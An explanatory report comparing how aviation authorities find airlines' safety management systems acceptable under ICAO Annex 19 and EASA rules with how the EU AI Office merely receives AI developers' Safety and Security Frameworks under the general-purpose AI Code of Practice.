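# How aviation authorities accept safety management systems and how the EU AI Office receives AI safety frameworks

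## Safety management systems and AI safety frameworks

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's systematic arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. Aviation rules around the world require airlines, aircraft manufacturers, maintenance companies and some other organisations to run one, and the public body that certifies the organisation must usually find its SMS acceptable. A Safety and Security Framework (Framework) is a much newer kind of document, in which a developer of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) models sets out how it will assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models. Developers that have signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, give their Frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which receives them without formally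 accepting them.

### The four components of an SMS

Safety work in aviation used to start from accidents. Investigators found a cause, and airlines, manufacturers and authorities then made changes to prevent it from recurring. With a safety management system (SMS), an organisation looks for hazards before they lead to an accident. *Safety Management Systems*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 final rule, defines an SMS as a formal, top-down approach to safety risk that covers the whole organisation and must have four components.

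Safety policy covers management's commitments and the assignment of safety roles. Safety risk management consists of identifying hazards, analysing the risk from each and choosing controls. The US rule defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. In safety assurance, the organisation monitors whether its controls work as expected. Safety promotion covers training, communication and efforts to build a culture in which people speak up.

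The FAA gives the example of an airline whose pilots start to find landings at one particular airport more difficult than before. Through safety promotion, the pilots know that the company wants to hear about such problems, and the safety policy makes a manager responsible for receiving their reports. After several reports about the same airport, the manager starts the risk management process. The airline analyses the hazard and notifies the airport, which may be the only party able to remove the cause. The FAA's example ends there, but under the fourth component, safety assurance, the airline would then monitor whether the reports decrease. If they did not, it would analyse the hazard again and look for a better control. Without an SMS, the pilots might not have reported the problem, and nobody would have seen the pattern.

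An SMS need only cover activities that directly affect aviation safety, so it does not have to cover payroll or the risk that someone slips on a wet floor at head office.

SMSs are widely adopted, but it is hard to establish how much they reduce accidents. The FAA reviewed 248 accidents among US commuter, charter and air-tour operators between 2015 and 2019 and identified 39 with deaths or serious injuries that it thought an SMS could have mitigated. It made that judgement in hindsight. The agency described the good reports from companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily as anecdotal, and it put no monetary value on the benefits of its SMS rule.

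### Who makes the aviation rules and who applies them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for States but does not certify airlines. Its standards on safety management systems (SMS) are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which first became applicable in November 2013. The annex requires each member State to make service providers have an SMS. "Service providers" is ICAO's term for organisations in international commercial air transport, aircraft design and manufacture, maintenance, air traffic services and training, and for certified aerodromes. Because the annex is addressed to States, an airline meets it by following the law of the State that oversees it, and that State decides whether the airline's SMS is acceptable.

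In the European Union, that law is mostly EU law, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the national aviation authorities apply between them. Operators certified for commercial air transport must have an SMS. Rules for maintenance organisations followed in December 2022, and rules for design and production organisations in March 2023.

The FAA writes and applies the detailed American rules, often because Congress has told it to. Congress ordered an SMS rule for airlines in 2010. The FAA issued it in 2015, as Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, and by 2018 every airline under that rule had an SMS acceptable to the agency. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement to manufacturers. The FAA did so in a 2024 rule, which also covered commuter and charter operators and commercial air tours.

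### Which AI developers owe the extra duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. They must document their models and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the most advanced on the market.

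Under Article 51, a model belongs to the group if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces this rule from the consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Assessing every model this way would be slow, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic calculation by a computer, such as one multiplication.

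Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter complained about this on the day the chapter came out. In their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, but a year later it was still 10^25.

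The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) lists four extra duties for these providers under Article 55 of the Act. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure. The Act is vague on how to do any of this, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the providers with systemic-risk duties. According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act.

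The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has declined to sign, and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing brings less legal protection than some early commentary suggested. It does not provide a "presumption of conformity", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026, although CSET described the benefit that way. Only harmonised European standards can provide such a presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

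### What a Framework contains

A Framework is a high-level description of the processes and measures that a signatory has, or plans to have, for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code also requires it to cover:

- the points in a model's life at which the signatory will run quick additional evaluations, for instance after a given amount of training, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria by which the signatory decides that a risk is acceptable, including a set of risk tiers;
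- the safety and security measures it would need once a model reached each tier;
- its estimate of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk;
- how the signatory will update the Framework.

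A signatory must define the tiers by measurable model capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The four risks that every signatory must assess are cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For cyber attack, a tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help. The Framework would then describe the safeguards that the company needs before it goes ahead with a model that has this ability.

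Each signatory chooses how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, the tiers are valuable because a company that has committed to them in advance cannot quietly relax its tolerance when a release is near. This protection is only partial, because a signatory may revise its Framework as long as it logs how and why it did so.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles that a signatory must define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

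The Framework covers the company's whole process. For each model, or sometimes for a group of related models, the signatory also writes a Model Report, which contains the detailed case that the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory sends both documents to the AI Office, each by its own deadline.

### The AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of January 2024, whereas EASA is a separate agency. The Office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. One unit deals with AI safety. Others promote robotics, innovation or the use of AI in health care, so the number of people available to read Frameworks is much smaller than the total.

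Since 2 August 2026 the office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence of three. First, the office can demand documents and information. If that is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code. Finally, it can require a provider to take measures, including, in an extreme case, withdrawing the model from the market. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

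The AI Office has no power to license, so a developer needs no certificate from it to release a model in Europe. An airline, by contrast, cannot start carrying paying passengers until an authority has certified it.

### How far the two are comparable

Both an SMS and a Framework concern how an organisation manages risk, rather than the safety of one product. In aviation law, a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, while the SMS belongs to the company that designs, builds or flies the aircraft. The Code similarly separates the Framework from the Model Report. Each of the four SMS components also has a rough equivalent in the Code.

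| SMS component | At an airline | Nearest equivalent in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Management's commitments and safety roles | Allocation of responsibility and resources for systemic risk |
| Safety risk management | Finding hazards, analysing them, choosing controls | Identifying and analysing systemic risks, applying the tiers, adding safeguards |
| Safety assurance | Monitoring whether the controls work | Monitoring models after release; assessing the Framework at least once a year |
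| Safety promotion | Training and a culture of reporting | Measures to promote a healthy risk culture |

In its October 2026 study, the European Commission notes that the Code's measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

An SMS is a working system of people, reports, meetings, decisions and records, whereas a Framework is a document that describes a system, as an airline's SMS manuals do. The Code requires signatories to implement their Frameworks, and regular assessments must cover both whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Something like an SMS should therefore exist behind every Framework. But the AI Office cannot tell from the Framework alone whether the company follows it, just as an aviation authority could not tell from an airline's manual alone whether pilots ever file reports.

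An airline can test its controls against a steady supply of ordinary flights, whereas signatories of the Code have much less experience to draw on for some of the risks in a Framework, such as loss of control over a model. The signatories recognise in the Code that the best methods for ensuring safety are still evolving.

The two systems also differ in what the authority does with the material. In aviation, acceptance is an authority's finding that a submission meets the rules. It can be less formal than an approval, which is a positive decision that the authority usually records in writing, but it still requires a judgement. Receipt means only that a document has reached an authority, which has no duty to judge it or reply. Aviation does not always require acceptance either. Since 2024 the FAA has relied on many operators' own declarations that they comply, which it may check later, and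 Europe allows some operators to declare compliance instead of seeking a certificate. Because aviation authorities can sometimes do without acceptance, it is unclear what acceptance adds to a safety document that an authority would otherwise only receive.

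## What it means for an SMS to be acceptable to the State

The international requirement for an acceptable SMS is in chapter 4 of Annex 19. ICAO revised the chapter in 2025, and the new wording, in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), has applied since 26 November 2026. The requirement is older than this revision, which moved its paragraphs from a general section to section 4.2, "SMS acceptability". Under each paragraph, the SMS of a certain kind of service provider "shall be made acceptable to" a certain State.

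### Which State decides

| Service provider | State to which its SMS must be acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airlines and other certified operators in international commercial air transport | State of the Operator, where the company has its principal place of business |
| Certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally | State of the Operator |
| Approved maintenance organisations that serve these operators | The State or States responsible for the organisation's approval |
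| Approved training organisations whose training involves risks from aircraft operations | The State or States responsible for the organisation's approval |
| Organisations responsible for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller type | State of Design, which has jurisdiction over the design organisation |
| Manufacturers of aircraft, engines or propellers | State of Manufacture, which has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly |
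| Air traffic service providers | The State responsible for designating the provider |
| Operators of certified aerodromes and heliports | The State responsible for certifying the site |

Amendment 2 added the operators of remotely piloted aircraft, the maintenance organisations that serve them, and the heliports.

In most cases the State in the right-hand column already certifies or approves the organisation, so the SMS does not add a new authority. One company may still answer to several States. A repair company with approvals from three States has to satisfy all three, and a manufacturer that designs an aircraft in one State and assembles it in another answers to both. ICAO says it does not intend its standards to promote duplicate oversight of companies with several approvals, but under section 4.2 one State's finding cannot substitute for another's. A State can delegate the work to another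 State or a regional body but remains responsible for it.

It is not always obvious which State is the State of the Operator. ICAO's *Manual of Procedures for Operations Inspection, Certification and Continued Surveillance* (2010) stated that no ICAO document had yet defined an operator's principal place of business. It advised looking at the facts of each case and comparing the importance of the company's various places of business.

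Section 4.3 has a different rule for international general aviation, which here means operators that fly large or turbojet aeroplanes across borders without selling transport to the public, such as companies with their own business jets. The State of Registry, where the aircraft is registered, must set criteria for these operators' SMSs to meet, and the criteria must cover the same SMS framework that applies to airlines. Section 4.3 does not use the phrase "made acceptable", so the State need not decide whether each operator's SMS is acceptable.

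ICAO also recommends that States consider from time to time whether other sectors, such as ground handling, should have an SMS. Section 4.2 does not require an SMS in a sector added this way to be acceptable to the State.

### What the annex does not specify

The definitions chapter of Annex 19 does not include "acceptable". ICAO explains in the foreword that it defines terms that have no accepted dictionary meaning, so it presumably considered the ordinary meaning sufficient. The annex does not specify what form the State's answer must take, such as a certificate or letter, or what the service provider must send. The provider must keep operational records and an SMS manual describing its safety policy, processes and lines of accountability, but the annex does not require it to submit them.

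The annex is more specific about what an SMS must contain. An appendix divides the four components into twelve elements, including appointing a safety manager, identifying hazards, managing change and training staff. The SMS must cover a defined scope of products and services and include a system description that identifies the organisation's interfaces with others, such as an airline's dealings with its maintenance contractor.

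Most of the elements require a process. For hazards, the provider must "develop and maintain a process to identify hazards", using both reactive and proactive methods. Two inspectors could therefore agree that an airline has such a process but disagree about whether it is good enough. Before Amendment 2, ICAO also recommended that States ensure that a provider's safety performance targets and indicators (such as the number of unstable approaches per thousand landings) were acceptable to them. ICAO has deleted that recommendation, and now only the SMS has to be acceptable.

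Section 4.2 also sets no date for the decision. Another appendix to the annex indirectly sets one for new organisations, because it requires States to have documented procedures to ensure that organisations meet the requirements before they use the privileges of a certificate or approval. An SMS is one of the requirements for an airline, so the State should have judged it before the airline's first commercial flight. If a heliport was already certified when the SMS duty took effect, the State must ensure that the heliport has an implementation plan, but the annex sets no date by which its SMS must be acceptable.

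ICAO evidently expects States to have some procedure for accepting an SMS. Its impact assessment for Amendment 2 included the cost to States of developing "processes for the acceptance, surveillance and on-going monitoring of the SMS" in the newly covered sectors. Its list of tasks for States includes requiring service providers to update their SMSs to be acceptable under the amended national rules. An SMS that a State accepted in 2020 may therefore need changes to be acceptable in 2027.

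### Approval and acceptance

ICAO explains acceptance more fully in the guidance on certifying airlines attached to its *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), which covers the operation of aircraft. The guidance describes several kinds of authorisation, which differ in formality.

The most formal type of approval a State gives an airline is a "specific approval". It adds an entry to the operations specifications, the document that accompanies an airline's certificate and lists what the airline may do. Airlines need a specific approval to carry dangerous goods as cargo, for example.

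An ordinary approval is also a formal act. Some States require the head of the authority, or an official with delegated power, to issue a written instrument for every approval, while others allow various documents as evidence. Airlines need approval for their flight crew training programmes and for their minimum equipment lists, which show what equipment may be out of order at departure.

Other standards in Annex 6 use phrases such as "acceptable to the State" or "satisfactory to the State". According to ICAO, these standards do not necessarily require an approval, but they require the State "to at least accept the matter at issue" after a specific review or evaluation.

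That passage is the closest ICAO's guidance comes to defining "acceptable", and it indirectly supports reading section 4.2 of Annex 19 as a duty to review each SMS and reach a conclusion. The passage is guidance and does not bind States, and it applies to a list of Annex 6 provisions that does not include the SMS. However, ICAO compiled the first edition of Annex 19 from safety management provisions in six older annexes, including Annex 6, so the same phrase probably requires no less in Annex 19 than it did in Annex 6.

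Under the guidance, the inspector should check that an airline's manual has all the required contents and consider whether its policies and procedures would produce the desired outcome. For example, an operations manual that merely mentions flight plans would not be enough, because the crew needs step-by-step instructions for completing one. ICAO adds that people who evaluate specialised practices should be currently qualified in them.

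States record acceptance in different ways. Some issue a formal document for each manual and each amendment. Others use a conformance report, in which the airline explains how it will comply with every applicable regulation and refers to the relevant parts of its manuals. The airline revises the report as the authority asks for changes, and the authority keeps the final version in its certification records.

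A State can also choose to be more formal than the standard requires. Annex 6 requires operators to keep their aircraft airworthy under procedures "acceptable to the State of Registry". ICAO's *Requirement on Operator continuing airworthiness* reports that some States meet this standard by issuing acceptances or approvals to the people who manage the work. Acceptance can therefore range from a note on file to a signed approval, depending on the State.

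An airline eventually gets an explicit answer, whatever the State does about individual documents, because it needs an operator certificate. ICAO describes the certificate as the State's method of controlling its operators. The authority evaluates the applicant's documents, then inspects its organisation and watches demonstrations of its operations before issuing the certificate. It should be able to suspend or revoke the certificate if the airline later fails to meet the conditions. In the 2010 edition of the manual, ICAO told States they would need to evaluate the performance of operators' SMSs but did not explain in detail how. ICAO has since published a sixth edition.

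### Acceptance by silence

The State may accept a matter it has reviewed by not specifically rejecting it within a defined period, according to *ICAO Annex 6, Part I Operational Certification and Supervision*, a summary by the aviation training company Sofema Online.

Suppose an airline sends its authority a revised SMS manual, and national rules give the authority 30 days to object. An inspector reads the manual, finds nothing wrong and does not reply. On the thirty-first day, the manual counts as accepted.

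Silent acceptance is the form of acceptance closest to mere receipt, and the airline may experience both in the same way, because it sends a document and hears nothing. When an authority merely receives a document, 30 days of silence have no effect, and nobody can infer that the authority is content. Under a rule of silent acceptance, the authority has a task to do before the deadline, and if it does not object, the document is treated as meeting the requirements. The authority may later find it harder to say that it never agreed to the contents.

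The weakness of silent acceptance is that it presupposes a review without showing that one took place. An overworked authority can accept a manual by leaving it unread for 30 days, and its silence looks the same as that of an authority that studied every page. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the authority keeps a record of its review.

Section 4.2 of Annex 19 does not rule out a State accepting an SMS by silence. A State that accepted a new airline's SMS this way would still need the documented procedures that the annex requires before certification, and the airline would still need its certificate. Acceptance by silence is therefore likely to matter more for later revisions to an SMS than for the first decision.

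ICAO uses a similar procedure with its own members. When it sent Amendment 2 to States in July 2025, it asked them to register any disapproval before 4 November and told them that it would treat no reply as no disapproval. Only a majority of States could have stopped the amendment. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists it.

### Assessment after acceptance

Amendment 2 made a bigger change to what happens after acceptance. ICAO previously recommended that States periodically review the safety performance of individual service providers. Under standard 3.4.1.3, which replaced that recommendation, States "shall implement mechanisms" to periodically assess the SMS of each kind of provider in the table above and to monitor providers' safety performance. The duty of periodic assessment does not cover the general aviation operators under section 4.3, although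 the duty to monitor performance appears to include them.

In ICAO's annexes, changing "should" to "shall" turns a recommended practice, which States undertake only to try to follow, into a standard, which they undertake to follow. The new standard also concerns the SMS itself. A review of safety results alone could miss that an airline's reporting system was falling into disuse if the airline had had no accidents for several years.

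ICAO has not set an interval for these assessments. Its older guidance in Annex 6 suggests annual or semi-annual inspections as a good starting point for checking that earlier approvals and acceptances are still justified. ICAO refers States to its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) for the method. The manual has a chapter on safety management by States, but it is older than the standard it is supposed to explain. ICAO planned a new edition for the end of 2025, but its website was still offering the 2018 edition in November 2026.

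The *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019) from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), a forum of aviation authorities, offers more practical help. ICAO hosts it on its website. An inspector goes through a list of indicators and decides whether each is present, suitable, operating or effective. For example, hazard reporting is present if the manual has a procedure for it, suitable if the procedure fits the airline's size and work, and operating if pilots file reports. It is effective only if the reports lead to controls that reduce the hazards.

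A new airline can show an inspector that its procedures are present and suitable, but it has made too few flights to show that they are effective. Acceptance at certification must therefore rest largely on the design of the SMS, and the State can judge the results only later. SM ICG recommends regularly re-evaluating every item through visits, meetings and document reviews. The authority may also need to check whether a procedure is still suitable as the organisation matures or its approval changes.

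The State's view of an SMS can affect how much freedom a company has. Another new standard, previously only a recommendation, requires States to have a surveillance policy that specifies when a provider with an SMS may resolve certain safety issues internally, to the authority's satisfaction.

### Who remains responsible for safety

An airline keeps its responsibilities when the State accepts its SMS. According to a note in chapter 2 of Annex 19, no provision of the annex "is intended to transfer to the State the responsibilities" of the service provider. Notes in ICAO's annexes are not part of the standards, so this one clarifies how to read the rules without adding an obligation.

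Each service provider must name an accountable executive, who is responsible for implementing and maintaining an effective SMS regardless of any other duties. The executive can delegate tasks but not this accountability. If an airline has underestimated a hazard, it must correct its analysis even if the authority has already accepted its SMS. National law determines how far a court would take that acceptance into account after an accident.

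ICAO accepts that States may oversee their operators in various ways, but a State remains responsible for safe operations whichever method it uses. An authority that accepted a poor SMS could therefore have failed in its oversight, even though the airline remained fully responsible for the SMS.

### States that depart from the standards

Under Article 38 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a State that does not fully comply with an ICAO standard, or has different rules, must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force" because they bind a State only to the extent that it has not filed a difference. States had until 26 October 2026 to report the differences that would exist when Amendment 2 became applicable a month later.

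A State can file a difference because its rule is stricter than ICAO's, pursues the same aim by other means, gives less protection, or does not exist. It has to consider its practice as well as its legislation. A State whose law requires an acceptable SMS, but whose authority has no inspectors to assess one, would not comply in full. Where section 4.2 applies, a State whose authority relies on operators' declarations, as the FAA now does in many cases, has to consider whether the authority's later checks amount to finding each SMS acceptable.

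Other States and airlines can use the notifications to see where national rules differ. Australia, for example, publishes its differences in Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026). The system depends on States reporting promptly, but ICAO acknowledges that its governing bodies have repeatedly found the timeliness of notifications "not entirely satisfactory", so the absence of a filed difference is weak evidence that a State assesses its airlines' SMSs. ICAO also audits States' safety oversight and has developed new audit questions about SMSs that take Amendment 2 into account.

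## How European authorities check an SMS before issuing a certificate

Annex 19 lets each State decide how to assess whether an airline's SMS is acceptable. EU member States share one procedure, set out in Regulation (EU) No 965/2012 on air operations. Rules whose codes begin with ARO apply to authorities, and those whose codes begin with ORO apply to operators. When a new airline applies for an air operator certificate (AOC), the authority examines its SMS together with its manuals, managers and training before issuing one.

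EASA publishes two kinds of non-binding text alongside the regulation. Its "acceptable means of compliance" describe ways to satisfy a rule, and its guidance material explains the rules. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026) prints the regulation and both kinds of text together. The regulation covers SMSs only briefly, and most of the detail is in the non-binding text.

### The SMS as part of a management system

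The main rule, ORO.GEN.200, requires an operator to have a "management system", without the word "safety" in front. *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, a page from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, lists clear lines of responsibility, a safety policy, a process for identifying hazards and managing risks, competent staff, and documentation of the key processes. The operator must also have a compliance monitoring function, which audits whether the operator follows the rules and its own procedures.

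ICAO's SMS is therefore part of a larger system. EASA's reason is that decisions about finance or staffing can affect safety, and an SMS run separately from the rest of the company could miss those effects. EASA also wanted airlines to build on the quality systems and internal audits they already had under older European rules. It regards internal audit as essential and considers Annex 19 less clear about it. An airline may keep calling its system an SMS if it can show that the system meets all the requirements.

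An auditor doing compliance monitoring can establish that crews follow the de-icing procedure exactly, but risk management is needed to discover that the procedure is inadequate for a new type of aircraft.

A company that holds several certificates, for example as an airline and a maintenance organisation, may run one management system for all of them, according to EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*. Maintenance and design organisations had their own transition periods.

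The expected amount of paperwork depends on the operator's size. EASA treats an operator as complex if more than 20 full-time equivalent staff work in the regulated activity. A smaller operator may also count as complex if, for instance, it contracts out much of its work or flies offshore or in mountains. Complex operators should have a safety management manual covering twelve topics, from the scope of the SMS to emergency response planning. EASA's guidance also allows for a one-person company in which the owner fills every management post and someone independent does the audits.

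### Whether the SMS receives its own approval

Under ARO.GEN.310, an authority that receives an application must verify that the organisation complies with the applicable requirements, including ORO.GEN.200, the SMS requirement. It issues the certificate once it is satisfied. The authority must therefore reach a conclusion about the SMS, but ORO.GEN.200 does not provide for an SMS approval, so the airline learns of that conclusion through the certificate.

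EASA reads the regulation the same way for managers. Asked how an authority accepts a safety manager, EASA explained that the operators' part of the regulation no longer mentions acceptance of nominated managers. At initial certification, the authority reviews their nomination as part of the general check, and issuing the AOC covers it.

When EASA is the certifying authority, it records approvals in a signed document or certificate and notifies applicants of acceptances by letter. An airline could therefore receive a letter accepting its safety management manual before it has a certificate, but the letter would not entitle it to carry passengers.

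After certification, an airline must obtain prior approval under ORO.GEN.130 for any change that affects its lines of safety responsibility or its safety policy, even though the regulation does not require separate approval of a new airline's original policy. The airline handles other changes under a procedure that the authority has approved, and notifies the authority of them. Replacing the safety manager normally needs no prior approval, unless the accountable manager also does that job.

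### From application to certificate

The authority is normally the one designated by the member State where the airline has its principal place of business. A State can also transfer the task to EASA, and EASA's *5 phases to an AOC* (2024) describes the process in that case. National authorities apply the same regulation but may use other forms and divide the work differently.

Before applying, the company sends EASA a pre-assessment form and attends a meeting in Cologne, where EASA makes sure the company understands the rules. The State separately examines the company's finances for its operating licence. If the business does not look viable, certification may stop until it does.

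The formal application should arrive at least 90 days before the airline plans to start flying. The proposed accountable manager (ICAO's "accountable executive") and the compliance monitoring manager both sign it. The airline must state that it has checked all its documents against the requirements, and it must send completed checklists showing how it complies with each one. One checklist covers compliance monitoring and another covers the SMS, so the airline has assessed its own SMS on paper before EASA starts. The airline may send the operations manual and related checklists later, but at least 60 days before the planned start.

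The application also names the airline's managers. Under ORO.AOC.135, the airline must nominate people responsible for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness (keeping the aircraft fit to fly). EASA also receives forms and CVs for the accountable manager, safety manager and compliance monitoring manager. According to EASA's guidance, the managers for flight operations, training and ground operations should have five years of relevant work experience, including at least two in the aeronautical industry.

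An EASA project manager first checks that the package is complete and generally acceptable, then confirms this at a meeting. EASA warns applicants that accepting the package does not mean accepting or approving any of the attachments, so it has not yet judged the SMS documents at this stage.

EASA then reviews the documents in detail. If a manual is incomplete or does not comply with the regulations, the project manager requests corrections, which the applicant must make before the next phase begins. EASA may also interview the accountable manager and the nominated managers. An interview can reveal problems that are not visible in a manual, such as a safety manager who cannot explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

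Inspectors then visit the company to examine its facilities, staffing, safety risk management, compliance monitoring, training and crew rosters, and they observe demonstration flights over the planned routes. The visit is a normal part of European certification. CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.310(a) Initial certification procedure*, the British regulator's version of a text the United Kingdom took over from the EU, recommends that the authority assess the management system, review the manuals and audit the organisation at its premises. It also recommends that the authority require demonstration flights or inspect a flight at the earliest opportunity.

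The inspectors report all deficiencies to the applicant. EASA issues the AOC only when the applicant has corrected them all and the project manager and inspectors have confirmed the corrections. The airline also needs an approved organisation to manage the airworthiness of its aircraft, and the State must confirm that matters such as the operating licence and security programme are in order.

### When the SMS falls short

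Under EASA's procedure, a new airline with an inadequate SMS does not get its certificate until it has fixed the problem, and a promise to fix it later is not enough. The 90 days are the minimum notice an applicant must give, and EASA may take longer if information is missing or corrections are slow. It may also suspend the process over major deficiencies. The applicant cannot earn money from passengers in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to fix the SMS.

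Once the airline has a certificate, the authority responds to shortcomings by issuing findings, which are formal notices that the airline does not comply with the rules. A level 1 finding concerns a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight. The authority must act immediately to prohibit or limit the airline's activities, and it may suspend or revoke the certificate. Lacking an accountable manager, a required part of the SMS, is enough for a level 1 finding.

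The authority issues a level 2 finding for less serious non-compliance. The airline has to identify the cause, propose a corrective action plan and show the authority that it has carried out the plan. The authority initially allows up to three months for this and may extend the deadline. If the airline does not produce an acceptable plan or misses the deadline, the authority raises the finding to level 1. EASA's *Draft ANNEX to draft COMMISSION IMPLEMENTING REGULATION (EU) …/…*, which is not law, would reword these rules but keep both levels.

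### The four levels of EASA's assessment tool

The regulation requires authorities to judge the SMS but gives little guidance on how. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023) is a guide for inspectors that covers ICAO's twelve SMS elements, compliance monitoring and dealings with other organisations. It draws on the older SM ICG tool and uses the same four levels: present (documented), suitable, operating and effective (achieving the desired outcome).

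The tool describes each level for each element. Its entry on occurrence reporting covers both the reports that EU law requires and those that staff make voluntarily.

| Level | What the tool describes | Evidence an inspector might use |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A confidential reporting system with a database, assigned responsibilities, feedback and timescales | The manual and job descriptions |
| Suitable | A system that staff can easily reach and use, with a way to capture problems from contractors | A trial of the reporting form and interviews with staff |
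| Operating | Staff file reports, trained people investigate the causes, and the organisation gives feedback within its own timescales | Reports from several months, with the dates of investigations and replies |
| Effective | Staff trust the system, and managers act on reports in good time and use them in decisions | Changes that managers made because of reports, and staff who are not afraid to report |

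In the FAA's example, pilots report difficult landings at one airport. Reporting is "operating" if an investigator studies the landings and answers the pilots. It becomes "effective" if the airline then changes something, such as its training for that approach, and the landings improve. The tool does not require expensive technology. A locked box for paper reports may suit a small company, while a large one may need a phone app.

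Under the tool, all processes should reach the first two levels for initial certification, and an airline can show both before its first commercial flight. If any process falls short of either level, the authority should not grant the approval. Inspectors can do much of this work at their desks, although EASA recommends visiting the premises to interview managers and staff.

EASA's certification leaflet seems to require more, because inspectors are to evaluate the "implementation and effectiveness" of the applicant's procedures during the demonstrations. A demonstration flight can show that the crew knows how to file a report, and an exercise can show that the safety office knows how to handle one. But these demonstrations cannot establish the fourth level at this stage, because they cannot show that staff will still trust the system after someone has reported an embarrassing mistake.

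The airline should reach the third level within its first oversight planning cycle, the period over which the authority plans its audits and inspections. This is normally no more than 24 months for a certified organisation. If a process is not operating by then, the inspector should raise a finding. If it is operating but not effective, the inspector normally makes only an observation, which suggests an improvement. The exception is an organisation that repeatedly ignores signs that its system is ineffective, or does nothing to improve it.

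In practice, an airline can keep its certificate even if its SMS is not fully effective, but a better SMS can qualify it for lighter oversight. An authority may extend the oversight planning cycle to 36 months, and in some cases 48, if the airline meets several conditions, including having no level 1 findings. The tool recommends extending the cycle only if every process is operating and hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change and compliance monitoring are effective.

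The tool is not legally binding, and EASA does not want inspectors to use it as a checklist. An organisation that satisfied every line might still have overlooked its largest risk. EASA also advises against using scores to pass or fail an organisation, because people might then work towards the score. This leaves much to the inspector's judgement, especially on whether a process is suitable, because EASA considers it impossible to define suitability for organisations of every type and size. It recommends specific training for inspectors, because assessing a management system differs from checking compliance with detailed rules.

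### Alternatives to EASA's published methods

Since EASA's acceptable means of compliance are not binding, an operator can satisfy ORO.GEN.200 in another way. Under ORO.GEN.120, a certified operator must send its authority a full description of the alternative, including any changes to its manuals and an assessment showing that the operator would still meet the rule. It may use the alternative only after the authority approves it and notifies the operator.

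The prior decision is needed because the rule is so general. ORO.GEN.200 requires an operator to identify hazards but does not prescribe how. The authority can compare an airline's manual with a method that EASA has published, but it has no such benchmark when the airline invents its own method, so somebody must decide whether that method satisfies the rule. If the airline could decide this alone, the authority might not discover a poor substitute until its next audit, after crews had relied on it for months.

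The regulation does not require an operator to have a safety manager, for example. The post comes from EASA's means of compliance for complex operators, and EASA stresses in its guidance that the safety manager should be the single focal point for the SMS. A complex airline that wanted to divide the job among three department heads would have to explain who would coordinate the SMS and how staff would know where to take a problem. It would then have to wait for the authority to make a formal decision, separate from the certificate, about that part of the SMS.

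EASA also suggests this route for operators that use the provisions for complex organisations but find some of those provisions inadequate for their kind of work. The AI Act has separate rules for developers that show compliance by alternative means.

### Operators that only declare

Under ORO.DEC.100, some European operators send the authority a declaration on a standard form before they start operating, instead of applying for a certificate. One group flies "complex motor-powered aircraft", such as business jets, for non-commercial purposes, as when a manufacturer flies its own managers between factories. The other group carries out specialised operations, such as aerial photography or crop spraying. According to EASA's *Who must submit a declaration?* (2017), these specialised operators must submit a declaration if they work commercially or fly complex aircraft. Commercial operators whose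 specialised work is high-risk also need an authorisation.

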